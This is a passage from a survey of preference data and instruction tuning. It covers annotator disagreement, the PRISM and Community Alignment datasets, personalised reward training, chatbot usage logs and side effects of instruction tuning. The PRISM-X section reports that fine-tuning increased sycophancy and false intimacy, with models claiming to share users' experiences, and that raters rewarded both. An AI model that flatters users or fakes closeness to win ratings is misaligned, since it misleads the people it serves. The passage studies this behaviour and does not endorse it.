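$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=e^{0.405/0.1}=\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{10}\approx 58$$

The trained model gives A about 98% of the time. The same weight turns a 55–45 split into 88–12 and a 51–49 split into 60–40. The model's answers would match the annotators' votes only at $\beta=1$. DPO has the same optimum. Real training stops short of that optimum, so these figures show only the direction and rough size of the effect.

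This amplification is not always a mistake. If the model can't tell its users apart, giving A nearly every time pleases about 60% of them, while copying the 60–40 split would please only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But this calculation counts all preferences as equally strong, so sixty people who slightly prefer the headings outvote forty who find the long reply useless. It also matters whether the same forty people lose on later prompts.

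A share of 60% can also describe two different groups of people. Everyone may be nearly indifferent and choose A six times in ten, or sixty people in a hundred may always want A and the other forty always want B. With one judgement per pair, a developer can't tell which. Some developers collect several judgements and keep only the majority's choice, which removes the forty votes for B before training starts. If the dataset records A as the winner every time, the loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, so the gap no longer settles at 0.41.

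### How often annotators disagree, and about what

Measuring disagreement requires several people's judgements of the same pair, and developers have seldom published these. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained them for two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each answer in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. HelpSteer2's first release had only average scores and left out examples with high disagreement, but a later release included the individual annotations.

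The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, except where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and coded the causes of disagreement. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

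| Cause of disagreement | What divided the annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail or explanation to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | Two valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Mostly creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | Mistakes that some annotators missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |
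| Technical level | How much knowledge to assume in the reader | 10% | 10% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How a model should decline or correct the user | 20% | 0% |

In one MultiPref example, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace made a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. Both are competent, and a reader's choice between them depends on how much advice they wanted. Labelling the causes of disagreement also involved judgement. When three of the researchers labelled the same 50 examples from each dataset, their agreement on the full set of causes was 0.59 and 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the researchers cited verbosity nearly twice as often as errors in HelpSteer2 and more than two and a half times as often in MultiPref.

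Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a reward model scored the two answers in a divided pair much further apart than the small gap theory predicts for cases like the 60–40 example. They trained the model on HelpSteer2's aggregated scores. The average gap was 1.57 points on pairs where annotators agreed, 1.34 on pairs with strong preferences on both sides, and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Training on every individual judgement generally made the gaps smaller but did not help the model distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones, probably because it has to generalise from visible features. If longer answers usually win, it will score a longer answer higher even on prompts where people disagree about length.

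LLM judges, which developers use in place of annotators, had the same problem. The judge in this study declared a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of those MultiPref pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%).

### Disagreement as information

Researchers in language technology long treated disagreement between annotators as noise and removed it by majority vote. In *Position*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue for preserving disagreement. They say it can improve a model because it shows developers which judgements are contested. They also consider preserving it an end in itself, since a preference dataset is meant to represent people's values, which differ. They want developers to release every annotator's labels, choose annotators as carefully as pollsters choose respondents, and collect ratings as well as comparisons. Where a system has to settle on one answer, they suggest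 following the example of courts, which issue a single ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it.

The first claim has some experimental support. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used agreement among MultiPref's four annotators to measure how strong each preference was. They trained a reward model to put a wider gap between the scores of two responses when annotators agreed on which was better than when they split. The model scored 3.0 percentage points higher than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench 2, a test with comparisons from outside the training data, and needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary model's final score. Using annotators' own ratings of their preferences as slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could have been due to chance. Using the time they took to decide did not help.

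This method treats a split vote as a weak preference. That is reasonable if the annotators were close to indifferent, but not if they felt strongly on both sides. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to identify divided pairs directly, using reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer as well as an average. They measured the probability that a model would rank a randomly chosen divided pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing would give 0.5. The ordinary reward models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49, while the new ones reached 0.62 on MultiPref and up to 0.65 on HelpSteer2. One version of the new models achieved this improvement while predicting annotators' choices as accurately as the ordinary models. However, a developer who used the new models to flag contested prompts would still flag many wrong ones.

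The obvious objection to collecting such data is cost. If four people judge each pair instead of one, the same budget covers a quarter as many pairs. Xu and colleagues accept that pluralism costs more and that separating genuine differences from mistakes is hard in practice. The errors in the table above are a reason not to preserve every disagreement as if it expressed a value.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

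MultiPref and HelpSteer2 contain disagreement, but their makers did not design them to represent any population. Two other public datasets started from that aim.

PRISM dates from late 2023, and *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. The organisers recruited 1,500 people in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for research participants. They took 300 people from Britain and 300 from the United States, with each group matched to its country's census by age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background and values and wrote a few sentences on how an AI system should behave. Then they wrote their own prompt and rated answers from up to four of 21 models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the model they rated highest. Some conversations could be about anything, while others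 had to be about the participant's values or a subject that people in their community argue about.

PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, all linked to the participants who gave them. The sample still leaned towards white, Western and English-speaking people. Because participants wrote their own prompts, two people almost never judged the same answers, so PRISM shows differences between people only indirectly. Kirk and colleagues mention a comparison with other datasets that found PRISM participants disliked informal answers while Reddit users liked them. A model's tone would therefore depend on which group's judgements a developer pooled to train it.

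Meta's Community Alignment dataset grew out of a survey described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the survey, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer of a Llama model. The researchers had prepared the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in the middle.

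The two scales came from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize individual autonomy. In all five countries, people's average scores clustered around the middle, but substantial numbers of people fell into every combination of the two scales.

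Some of that spread is probably noise. About 70% of the prompts concerned these scales, so each participant made roughly 14 relevant choices, or about seven per scale if the prompts were evenly divided. If participants picked among the three prepared answers at random, their averages would vary around the midpoint with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The models' answers were much more alike. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, almost all the models scored in the secular and self-expressive quarter. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring model. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time, averaged across models. Models leaned the same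 way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some moved towards traditional values in Hindi.

This matters for pooling because annotators can choose only among the answers they are shown. In the 60–40 example, the minority's preference at least enters the dataset. Suppose instead that someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", hoping for an answer that mentions their faith. If every candidate is secular, the dataset records which one they disliked least, but not that they wanted their faith mentioned.

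Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested how much this limits training. They took the prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o choose whichever answer better fitted a given value, as a person with that value might. They then used DPO and other standard methods to train models towards that value. With PRISM's original answers, the fine-tuned models beat the models they started from only about half the time, roughly what chance would give. The researchers also asked a single Llama model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" in one go, and training on those answers raised the win rate to between 70% and 90%. Because GPT-4o both labelled the data and scored the results, the experiment shows what a model can learn from each set of answers but gives little evidence about whether real people would like the outcome.

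The researchers used this way of generating answers to build the Community Alignment dataset. It differs from PRISM in several respects.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 in 75 countries | 3,603 in five countries |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Source of opening answers | 21 models, sampled separately | One model asked for varied answers, plus a default answer |
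| Conversations per annotator (median) | 6 | 26 |
| People judging the same prompt | 1 | At least 10, for 2,582 prompts |

Annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, and explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons. The dataset covers far fewer countries than PRISM but has many more judgements from each person, which a developer would need in order to learn what an individual wants.

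### PRISM-X: pooled and personal training compared

If people want different things, training a model on each person's own judgements should work better than training it on everyone's together. Researchers have mostly tested this on simulated users. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues tested it on real people by inviting PRISM's participants back two years after they gave their ratings. Of the 1,500 participants, 530 returned, from 52 countries.

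Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already fine-tuned. The pooled model was the base model trained further with DPO on all the PRISM preferences together. The personal model used a variant of DPO that also learns ten extra input vectors for each participant. These vectors go in front of the prompt and adjust the answers to that person, while everyone shares the same weights. The last model had no further training, but its instructions included a written description of the participant, either basic demographics or a summary that GPT-4o had made of their PRISM answers and conversations. Half the participants got a larger, 70-billion-parameter model for this condition.

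Participants completed four rounds, each on a different subject. Three of the subjects came from PRISM, and the fourth, emotional wellbeing, was new. In each round they wrote an opening prompt, picked the best of four answers, and then chatted with all four models side by side for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked and rated the conversations and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10, though no money changed hands.

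| Model | Chosen from the opening answers | Rating compared with base (0–100 scale) | Weekly bid compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on pooled preferences produced about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. The further gain from individual data was a statistically significant 1.5 points out of 100. The difference was borderline significant in the opening choices, and the researchers could not distinguish the two models in the rankings after the full conversation.

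Outdated preferences are unlikely to explain the small gain. Daily use of language models among the participants had risen from 5% to 32% since 2023, yet 92% agreed that their original statement of how an AI system should behave still reflected their views. A better explanation may be that people are inconsistent. When Kirk and colleagues compared each person's ratings with the ranking that person gave in the same round, the two agreed on the top model only 68.8% of the time. With that much noise, PRISM's median of six conversations per person is not much data for learning someone's tastes. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model was already partly personal, because the subjects people ask about reveal something about them, and the model can learn what people who ask such questions tend to like.

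The written descriptions did badly mainly because they made answers shorter. With them, opening answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 355 for the fine-tuned ones. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the penalty in the rankings was no longer significant. They also warn that they used small models and did not refine the instructions, so the result may not hold for leading commercial systems, which rely on such instructions.

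Length helped the fine-tuned models too. With each additional 100 characters, the odds that a participant would choose an opening answer were multiplied by 1.57. Adjusting for length sharply reduced the pooled model's advantage, but the personal model kept a significant lead over the base model on every main measure. The personal model therefore seems to have learned something about people from individual data beyond a preference for longer answers.

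GPT-5.4 scored the answers on other traits from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy by 0.50, specificity by 0.46 and relationship-seeking by 0.63. Relationship-seeking means behaving like a friend, for instance by claiming to have shared the user's experiences. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with more of any of these traits, even after adjustment for length. Specificity had the largest association, 4.9 rating points for each point on the grader's scale, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. If those associations are causal, the increase in specificity raised ratings by about 2.2 points, sycophancy by 1.1 and relationship-seeking by 0.7. In that case, participants mostly rewarded more useful answers, but a noticeable part of the gain came from flattery and false intimacy. The experiment lasted less than an hour on average, so it can't show whether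 people would still like those traits after months of use.

### Simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues also ran the whole experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant, based on the person's demographics, self-described values and statement about AI behaviour. If such simulations worked, developers could collect individual preferences cheaply and from any population.

On average, the simulated participants ranked the four models much as people did, though one version swapped the personal and pooled models. This was an easy test, since there were only four models to rank and fairly clear gaps between most of them. The simulations did much worse at predicting individuals. When GPT-4o read a participant's actual conversations, it identified that person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it held its own conversations in the participant's place, the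 figure was 32%.

The order of the models affected the simulations far more than it affected people. In the version where GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first model in its input best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, even though the researchers shuffled the order. For people, the model in each screen position won between 23% and 29% of the time.

The simulated conversations were also unlike the real ones. Real participants brought up abortion, immigration and recent news, while those simulated by GPT-4o more often raised general policy debates such as universal basic income. The simulated participants wrote polished prose and readily agreed with whatever the model told them. They differed from one another much less than real participants did, especially when discussing emotional wellbeing. A dataset built from them would therefore understate the variation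 that personalised training needs. Newer simulation methods may do better, since this one relied on a simple written profile and a model from 2024.

### How far pooled preferences carry over

Some evidence also supports pooling. A second group of annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the group whose choices were used to train it, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of its 40 contractors. Ouyang and colleagues also found that the second group agreed with one another slightly more often than the first, 77.3% of the time compared with 72.6%.

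Almost anyone would prefer an answer that follows instructions to one that ignores them, but people who agree on that can still disagree about whether a good answer should be long or short. Disagreements of this second kind were the most common in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Ouyang and colleagues called for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree. PRISM-X used a much broader group, and its pooled model still did nearly as well as the personal one. However, the pool included the returning participants' own ratings, so the experiment shows that pooling served its contributors fairly well, but not how well it would serve people who contributed nothing.

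In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets of PRISM, and did the same for the English part of Community Alignment. Each comparison was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five. This let them measure how much probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice with and without that comparison in its training data.

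Most comparisons were easy to predict whether or not the model had trained on them. In PRISM, when the subject was politically charged and the better answer depended on the reader's position, the model tended to give the recorded choice a middling probability, with or without training on it. Pooling should produce roughly this result when users disagree, because one person's choice raises the score and another's lowers it. The result could still be consistent with the confident scores that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found on divided pairs, because these probabilities are averages over many training runs, and individual models could each have been confident in different directions. Verhoeven and colleagues call the result tentative, and the pattern was much harder to find in Community Alignment, where the answers all came from one model.

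The reward model most strongly memorised comparisons where the annotator had rated one answer far above the other. A good reward model had been expected to learn general rules for such obvious cases and memorise the difficult ones. Widening the score gap on pairs with a clear winner is a safe way to lower the training loss, but it teaches the model little about contested cases.

In Community Alignment, the reward models were also markedly worse at predicting unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. These participants came almost entirely from a second wave of recruitment, which Meta had added to include more people with less schooling. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or in the subjects discussed that would explain the drop, and concluded that the models were memorising these participants' choices without learning to predict new ones.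 Adding this under-represented group's judgements to the dataset was therefore not enough for the reward models to predict its new choices as well as other people's.

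## Do instruction datasets match what people ask for?

Annotators can only judge answers to the requests they see. If users make different requests, careful judging won't help much, because the model is trained on the wrong tasks. In 2022, OpenAI tested how much this matters by comparing InstructGPT with models trained on public instruction data.

### A million examples of the wrong kind

FLAN and T0, two public collections from 2021, gather existing datasets for tasks such as classification and question answering, and add a written instruction to each task. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each collection. They then compared each model's answers to customers' prompts with those of their SFT baseline, the same GPT-3 trained only on their annotators' example answers. The FLAN model's answers won 29.8% of comparisons with the baseline,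 the T0 model's won 26.8%, and InstructGPT's won 73.4%.

InstructGPT's score reflects reinforcement learning as well as the choice of instructions, so the baseline, which had no reinforcement learning, is the fairer comparison. Trained on about 13,000 prompts, the baseline beat the models trained on FLAN and T0, even though the researchers had picked the FLAN and T0 checkpoints that scored best on their own reward model. The public data still helped somewhat, since annotators rated both of those models above plain GPT-3 and about level with GPT-3 when it had a well-chosen prompt.

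The annotators also sorted the customer prompts in the comparison dataset by type.

| Type of request | What the user wants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A new text, such as a story or an advertisement | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | An answer from general knowledge | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | A list of ideas | 11.2% |
| Chat | A conversation | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | A new version of a supplied text | 6.6% |
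| Summarisation | A shorter version of a supplied text | 4.2% |
| Classification | A label for a supplied text | 3.5% |
| Other | | 3.5% |
| Closed question answering | An answer found in a supplied text | 2.6% |
| Extraction | Particular details from a supplied text | 1.9% |

Ouyang and colleagues gave two explanations for the result. The first was that researchers build public datasets around tasks that a program can grade, especially classification and question answering, but those two kinds of task made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Their second explanation was that it is difficult to build public datasets with a wide enough variety of the inputs that real users care about.

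The answers differed too, and the experiment can't separate this explanation from the other two. The right answer to a classification task may be a single word, and a model trained on many such answers may answer too briefly when someone asks for a story. The comparison also favored the baseline, since people from one team of annotators wrote its example answers and judged the results. Ouyang and colleagues still expected that the most broadly capable model would be trained on both kinds of data.

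### What a wrong mix does to a score

Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of closed tasks, which have one right answer, and on 50% of open ones. Its overall success rate is the average of the two, weighted by how often each kind occurs. On a dataset with 80% closed tasks and 20% open ones, the model scores

$$0.8\times 90\%+0.2\times 50\%=82\%$$

If users ask for the reverse mix, the same model succeeds on

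$$0.2\times 90\%+0.8\times 50\%=58\%$$

of their requests. The model hasn't changed, and nobody has graded an answer wrongly. The 24-point gap comes entirely from the mix.

The wrong mix of tasks also misdirects later work. If a developer raises success on closed tasks by five points, overall success rises by four points on the dataset but only one in real use. The same improvement on open tasks would add one point on the dataset and four in real use, so a team that follows its dataset scores will choose the less useful project.

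A developer who knows the real mix can correct for the mismatch by giving each open example a weight of 4 and each closed one a weight of 0.25. This makes the estimate of real performance less precise, because a few examples now carry most of the weight. For 1,000 examples weighted this way, a standard formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives about 308, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 308 prompts drawn from actual use. Weighting also can't supply a kind of request that the dataset lacks.

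### Where later instructions came from

Most later datasets did not start from a measured mix of requests. In *Self-Instruct*, a method from 2022, a language model expands a small set of prompts written by people into a large collection of instructions and answers. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) traces how developers adapted this idea to programming. Code Alpaca applied it directly. Evol-Instruct, the method behind WizardCoder, repeatedly rewrites simple instructions into more complex ones. OSS-Instruct, the method behind Magicoder, gives a model a piece of open-source code and has it write a matching instruction.

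Evol-Instruct and OSS-Instruct both widen the range of instructions, but neither measures how often users would ask for them. Evol-Instruct deliberately makes problems harder, which may teach more per example but moves the dataset away from simple requests. OSS-Instruct starts from code that people wrote, but a model still invents the request.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) presents a dataset of conversations in 35 languages, in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote both the user's and the assistant's side. The volunteers used their own words, but someone contributing to a public dataset has a different reason to write than someone who needs an answer.

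Logs avoid that problem. WildChat, a public dataset from 2024, contains conversations with an independent chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. The requests are real, but they come only from people who found that chatbot and agreed to share what they wrote for research.

### What people ask chatbots for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and academic economists, is the largest public study of chatbot use. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and had a language model classify one message from each. No researcher read the messages, so the team checked the classifier against people's judgements of messages from WildChat.

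About 29% of messages asked for practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and ideas tailored to the user. By mid-2025, writing and information seeking each accounted for about 24%. Programming made up only 4.2% over the whole period. In another classification, 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked the model to produce something, and 11% did neither.

About two thirds of the writing requests were to edit, translate or summarise a text the user supplied. InstructGPT's customers had asked for new text about four times as often as for rewriting or summarisation. The two studies define their categories differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that even a dataset of real requests can go out of date.

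OpenAI now publishes a monthly series called Signals, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) compares it with the earlier study. Signals and the earlier study use the same instructions to classify messages, according to the series' documentation, but their results differ.

| Share of ChatGPT messages | Writing | Seeking information |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study, July 2024 | 36% | 14% |
| 2025 study, mid-2025 | 24% | 24% |
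| Signals, July 2024 | 34.1% | 16.7% |
| Signals, June 2025 | 25.7% | 18.3% |
| Signals, September 2026 | 21.4% | 20.2% |

One possible reason is the unit of sampling. The 2025 study sampled conversations and took one message from each, while Signals samples a million messages a month. If conversations that seek information had about 30% fewer messages than the rest, they could make up 24% of conversations but only 18% of messages. A developer who draws training prompts from a log also has to choose between sampling conversations and sampling messages, and could shift the mix by several percentage points without noticing.

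Practical guidance was still the largest topic in September 2026, at 28.1%, and *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) puts coding help at 4.6%. Use at work is also becoming less concentrated in the most common activities. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work messages from nearly 100 countries into 165 activities. Search Engine Journal reports that in the 74 countries with complete data, the ten most common activities fell from an average of 56.0% of work messages in early 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026.

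Claude's users ask for different things than ChatGPT's. Chatterji and colleagues cite an earlier study in which programming made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations, and attribute the difference from ChatGPT partly to different users. In its usage report for June 2026, Anthropic (2026) classified what each conversation produced in Claude's chat product and in Cowork, which handles longer tasks. Explanations were the largest category at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth.

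How people use a model also depends on the product. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, users handed over a task with little further input in 77% of business use through its API, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. There is no single mix of requests for an instruction dataset to match, so a developer has to decide whose requests to train for.

What people ask for also varies by time of day, day of the week and time of year. Personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and on April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic's previous reports used seven-day samples. A training set drawn from one week in April could contain far more tax advice than users want in June.

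### Who is missing from the logs

Every log leaves people out, sometimes for good reasons such as privacy.

| Source | Whose requests it contains | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's customer prompts | Customers trying out models in OpenAI's Playground | Users of customers' finished products; nearly all languages but English |
| WildChat | Users of one independent chatbot who agreed to publication | People who used the companies' own apps or would not share |
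| Chatterji and colleagues | Logged-in adults on ChatGPT's consumer plans | Business, Enterprise and Education plans; under-18s; logged-out users; people who opted out of training; deleted conversations; closed or banned accounts |
| Signals | Adults with accounts on ChatGPT's consumer plans | Enterprise customers and users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent |
| Anthropic's figures on what conversations produce | Users of Claude's chat product and Cowork | Users of Claude Code, its programming agent, and of the programming interface |

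Some of these gaps bias the results in a predictable direction. Chatterji and colleagues found that 27% of messages in June 2025 concerned work, but their sample excluded accounts on business plans, so the share across ChatGPT is probably higher. They also suggest that programming may have moved from ChatGPT to coding tools. It is unknown how the results are affected by missing data from people who opted out of training or deleted their conversations, though these people may have had the most sensitive requests.

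Heavy users and rich countries also carry more weight in usage data. In the ChatGPT study, users under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. PPC Land reports that the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of Claude use, adjusted for population, in February 2026, up from 45% three months earlier.

A log also shows only what people ask of the product they have. Requests involving images and other media rose from 2% of ChatGPT messages to just over 7% in a year, with a spike in April 2025, after OpenAI had released better image generation. Some people presumably wanted pictures before then, but the log contained little sign of it. Logs also leave out people who are affected by a model's use but never write a prompt. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a patient whose doctor uses a model to take clinical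 notes. The patient has a strong interest in accurate notes, but any log would record only the doctor's requests.

### A request's wording and its purpose

A dataset whose requests match what users ask for could still have the wrong answers. Suppose someone types "Rewrite this email to make it more formal" about an email asking a client to pay an overdue invoice. More formal wording would satisfy the request, but also adding the amount and a deadline might get the invoice paid. The training record contains only the request and one answer, and the people who compiled it don't know whether the client paid.

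Researchers who study logs have the same difficulty. Chatterji and colleagues wanted to classify users' intentions but acknowledged that they could never observe them directly. They gave their classifier up to ten earlier messages, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear on its own. In their invented example, it follows a request for three cultural activities to do with teenagers.

A request like "10 more" is useless in a dataset of single requests, because the earlier message about teenagers is missing. If the dataset leaves out such requests, the model is trained on fewer of the short follow-ups people send when they correct an answer or change their minds.

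Training on single turns also discourages clarifying questions. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, each episode ended after one reply. Suppose a request has two possible readings and the model's best guess is right with probability $p$. A right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one 0, while a question costs the user some time, $c$, and then leads to the right answer. Asking is better whenever

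$$1-c>p$$

With $p=0.6$ and $c=0.1$, asking is worth 0.9 and guessing 0.6. But if the episode ends after one reply, the model never gets to give the right answer, and the reward model scores only the question. Unless annotators like questions, training will favour the guess. InstructGPT's annotators also skipped prompts whose task was very unclear, where a question would have helped most.

Some datasets contain whole conversations. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 chose between two replies at every turn, and OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote long exchanges. But comparing replies turn by turn rewards the reply that looks better at that moment, which may not lead to the best result later in the conversation.

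### Longer conversations

Real tasks often take many turns. Anthropic reports that when people use Claude's chat product or Cowork to write a blog post or article, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. A dataset record with one request and one finished post leaves out most of that work. In Claude Code, the median session that produces a blog post has a single human prompt, so the model makes many more of the decisions itself. A one-turn record also omits the intermediate steps in these sessions.

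*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) measured how models perform when they receive an instruction gradually. Laban and his colleagues split complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code, into fragments, and a simulated user revealed one fragment per turn. Across 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model got the complete instruction at once. Putting all the fragments into one message removed most of the loss, so the main problem was spreading them over several turns.

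The models often guessed at details the user had not yet given, answered in full too early, and then relied on that answer in later turns. Most of the decline came from less consistent results, and the rest from a smaller drop in the models' best performance. This pattern is consistent with training on complete, single requests, but the experiment did not vary the training data, so it can't establish the cause. The simulated users were also more passive than many people, who would object to a wrong guess. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle such conversations better.

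### Instructions that a program can check

It is easiest to measure whether a model followed an instruction when a program can check the result. InstructGPT's annotators recorded by hand whether an answer respected explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that automates this kind of check. It has about 500 prompts and 25 types of instruction, such as writing more than 400 words or using a keyword at least three times.

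A high success rate on single instructions can hide frequent failures on whole requests. If a model satisfies each of three independent instructions 90% of the time, it satisfies all three only $0.9^3\approx 73\%$ of the time. A user who asked for all three would count the other 27% of responses as failures.

IFEval's instructions are easy to generate and score, so developers began to train models on similar ones. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin and her colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington tested how well models' skill at following these instructions generalized to new ones. They built IFBench, which has 58 new kinds of checkable instruction, and found that most models had overfitted to the small set in existing benchmarks and performed poorly on the new ones. Reinforcement learning on a wider variety of instructions,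 with a program scoring the responses, improved results considerably.

The remedy worked because the researchers added more kinds of request, which supports Ouyang and colleagues' second explanation for the weakness of FLAN and T0. The remedy applies only to the parts of a request that a program can check, such as the length of a condolence letter, and not to whether the letter would comfort anyone.

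### What instruction tuning can make worse

Some uses of a model don't involve a request. A programmer who pauses in the middle of a function wants the missing lines without having to describe them. For this task, called infilling, developers split code into a beginning $p$, a middle $m$ and an end $s$. The model receives $p$ and $s$ and must produce $m$. Many code models learn to do this in pretraining, with special markers between the parts.

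Chang and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of two families of open code models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. The tuned versions tended to do better when a task came with structured guidance in natural language, but were often worse at filling gaps in existing code. This decline was smaller for Qwen's models than for DeepSeek's. In one example, a tuned model added unnecessary conditional branches, and the program failed to run.

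The researchers also fine-tuned a Qwen base model on Magicoder's data and tested it at intervals. Its instruction-following improved while its infilling generally declined, though not steadily. Training on instructions may overwrite earlier learning, or the model may not connect the infilling markers with the behavior it learned from them. A developer can avoid much of this decline by using the base model for code completion and the tuned one for written requests.

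Instruction tuning also reduces variety. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to pick a random whole number from 1 to 100. It returned 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When they asked it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A every time. Yet when they asked for the whole distribution in one reply, it gave 70% and 30%.

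To find out where this comes from, they compared open models before and after tuning. They measured the total variation distance between the probabilities they had asked for, $p_i$, and the frequencies they got, $q_i$:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i|p_i-q_i|$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 0.3 for a model that always answers A when the target is 70–30. The distances below are averages over five targets.

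| Model family | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The distance generally grew with tuning, although the base models were not reliable either, and the tuned Llama model did better than its base on the 70–30 target. In OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. More training alone doesn't explain the increase, because a Qwen model given further pretraining on trillions of tokens, but no instruction tuning, had a distance of 0.168.

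One possible reason is that the SFT loss is lowest when the model copies the proportions in its data. Instruction datasets usually have one answer per prompt and rarely include other acceptable answers, so training on them pushes that one answer's probability towards 1. Jang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit their result for Mistral, whose developers describe supervised fine-tuning without RLHF.

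Repeating one answer is an advantage for most factual questions. It is more of a problem when many people ask for baby names or story ideas and get much the same suggestions. It is also a problem when models simulate survey respondents. When Jang and colleagues asked each simulated person the same opinion question 50 times, 57% of person-question pairs produced the same answer every time.

The third drawback concerns false information in the prompt. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with an added paragraph arguing for a wrong option. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the paragraph switched to the wrong option. They placed the paragraph in the same message as the question, in a separate user message, or in an earlier message from the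 assistant.

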